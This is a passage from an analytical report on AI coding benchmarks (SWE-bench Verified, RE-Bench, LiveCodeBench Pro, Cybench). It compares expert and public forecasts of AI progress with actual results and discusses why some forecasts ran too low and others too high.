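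These studies focus less on efficiency. SWE-bench's tests check whether a fix works, and METR's maintainers had no separate category for slow code. The Rust version of Bun handles 3% to 5% more web requests per second than the Zig version and uses far less memory when it builds the same project thousands of times. But the agents copied the existing design, and Sumner credits much of the improvement to features of Rust, so these gains don't show that agents choose efficient methods themselves.

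RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning problems from METR, is slightly more relevant because one problem is to speed up a program for graphics processors. Scores run from 0 for the starting code to 1 for human experts, and can go higher. Epoch AI reports a best score of 1.13 at the end of 2025, which is Gemini 3 Pro's average on five of the problems. That average mixes speed with other goals, such as improving a model's accuracy. A better test would compare the speed of agents' code with that of code by a project's own developers, on tasks where speed is the aim.

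### Forecasts that were too low

In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts to predict the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of programming competition problems. The median forecast was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed, reaching the 2030 forecast more than four years early (*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*).

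The result is less dramatic when counted in problems. According to a comment under the report, the set contained 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts' forecast of 14% amounted to about two. At the time of the survey, the four best models had solved one each, and three different problems between them. A model with a 14% chance on each problem would solve five or more about 5% of the time, and the forecast was about the best score by any model, which made a high score by luck more likely. The experts were probably too cautious, but 15 problems are too few to tell by how much.

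The institute's panel also forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The survey opened on April 20, when the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) and 3 among the public.

Mythos Preview's result appeared on May 8, while the survey was still open. It was already above the public's forecast and about 20 minutes below the experts'. The forecasts implied that the horizon would double about every seven months, but it doubled within three weeks of the survey's start. One new model can cause a jump like that, so it doesn't establish a new rate. The other two forecasts will probably also be too low, but they aren't due until December.

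### Forecasts that were too high

Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked people to predict benchmark scores for the end of that year. Epoch AI's review of the 421 forecasters' predictions covers three benchmarks that involve a lot of coding.

| Benchmark | Best score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0%, then 71.7% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
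| RE-Bench | 0.60, then 0.61 after o3 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

In AI Digest's survey, the median forecaster expected a gain of 16 points over o3's score on SWE-bench Verified, but the actual gain was nine. o3 was announced while the survey was open, and *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) notes that people who answered afterwards were generally more optimistic. The ten forecasters who answered Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* (2025) were further off, with a median of 94.2% in February 2025.

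Some people who followed AI closely also expected too much progress on SWE-bench Verified. AI Futures Project's forecast of 85% by mid-2025 was too high. Its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that staff member Jonas Vollmer came tenth out of 413 in AI Digest's survey. He did worst relative to other forecasters on the SWE-bench Verified question, because he overestimated progress.

The faulty problems may explain part of the overestimate. With 82 of them in the set, scoring 88% requires solving at least 22 faulty problems, and scoring 94.2% requires at least 53. Based on its estimate that 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty, Epoch AI doubted that faults had held scores down, but OpenAI's audit has since found more. Still, models had between them solved 87% of the problems, so at least some of the faulty ones could be solved. The faults make it harder to tell from the score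 how wrong the forecasters were about what the models could do.

Forecasters have also overestimated how much AI speeds up programmers. In a reply to a reader, AI Futures Project says that its *AI 2027* scenario set this speedup too high for early 2025, and that the actual speedup reached that level only late in the year. At the time of the estimate, METR had not yet published its finding that AI slowed experienced open-source developers down. The estimate was less than a year too early, and it described the present rather than the future.

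The group has nevertheless since moved its forecasts earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a milestone at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, had expected this in late 2029 and now expects it in mid-2028. It is too early to check either forecast.

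Three groups overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, but they were all predicting the same benchmark in the same year, so this is closer to one error than three. Across the four benchmarks whose forecast dates have passed, forecasts were too low on two, too high on one and about right on one. Three misses can't split more evenly than two to one, so these results can't show a general tendency in either direction. They do rule out the claim that coding forecasts always predict progress later than it happens.

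AI Digest's forecasters also differ from the researchers in the 2016 survey. Most of the forecasters had some experience in AI, but half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and their AI Digest forecasts covered only one year. The closest parallel to the Python forecast is the LiveCodeBench Pro forecast for 2030, in which experts looked several years ahead and were too cautious by a similar amount. That comparison depends on one model's results on 15 problems.
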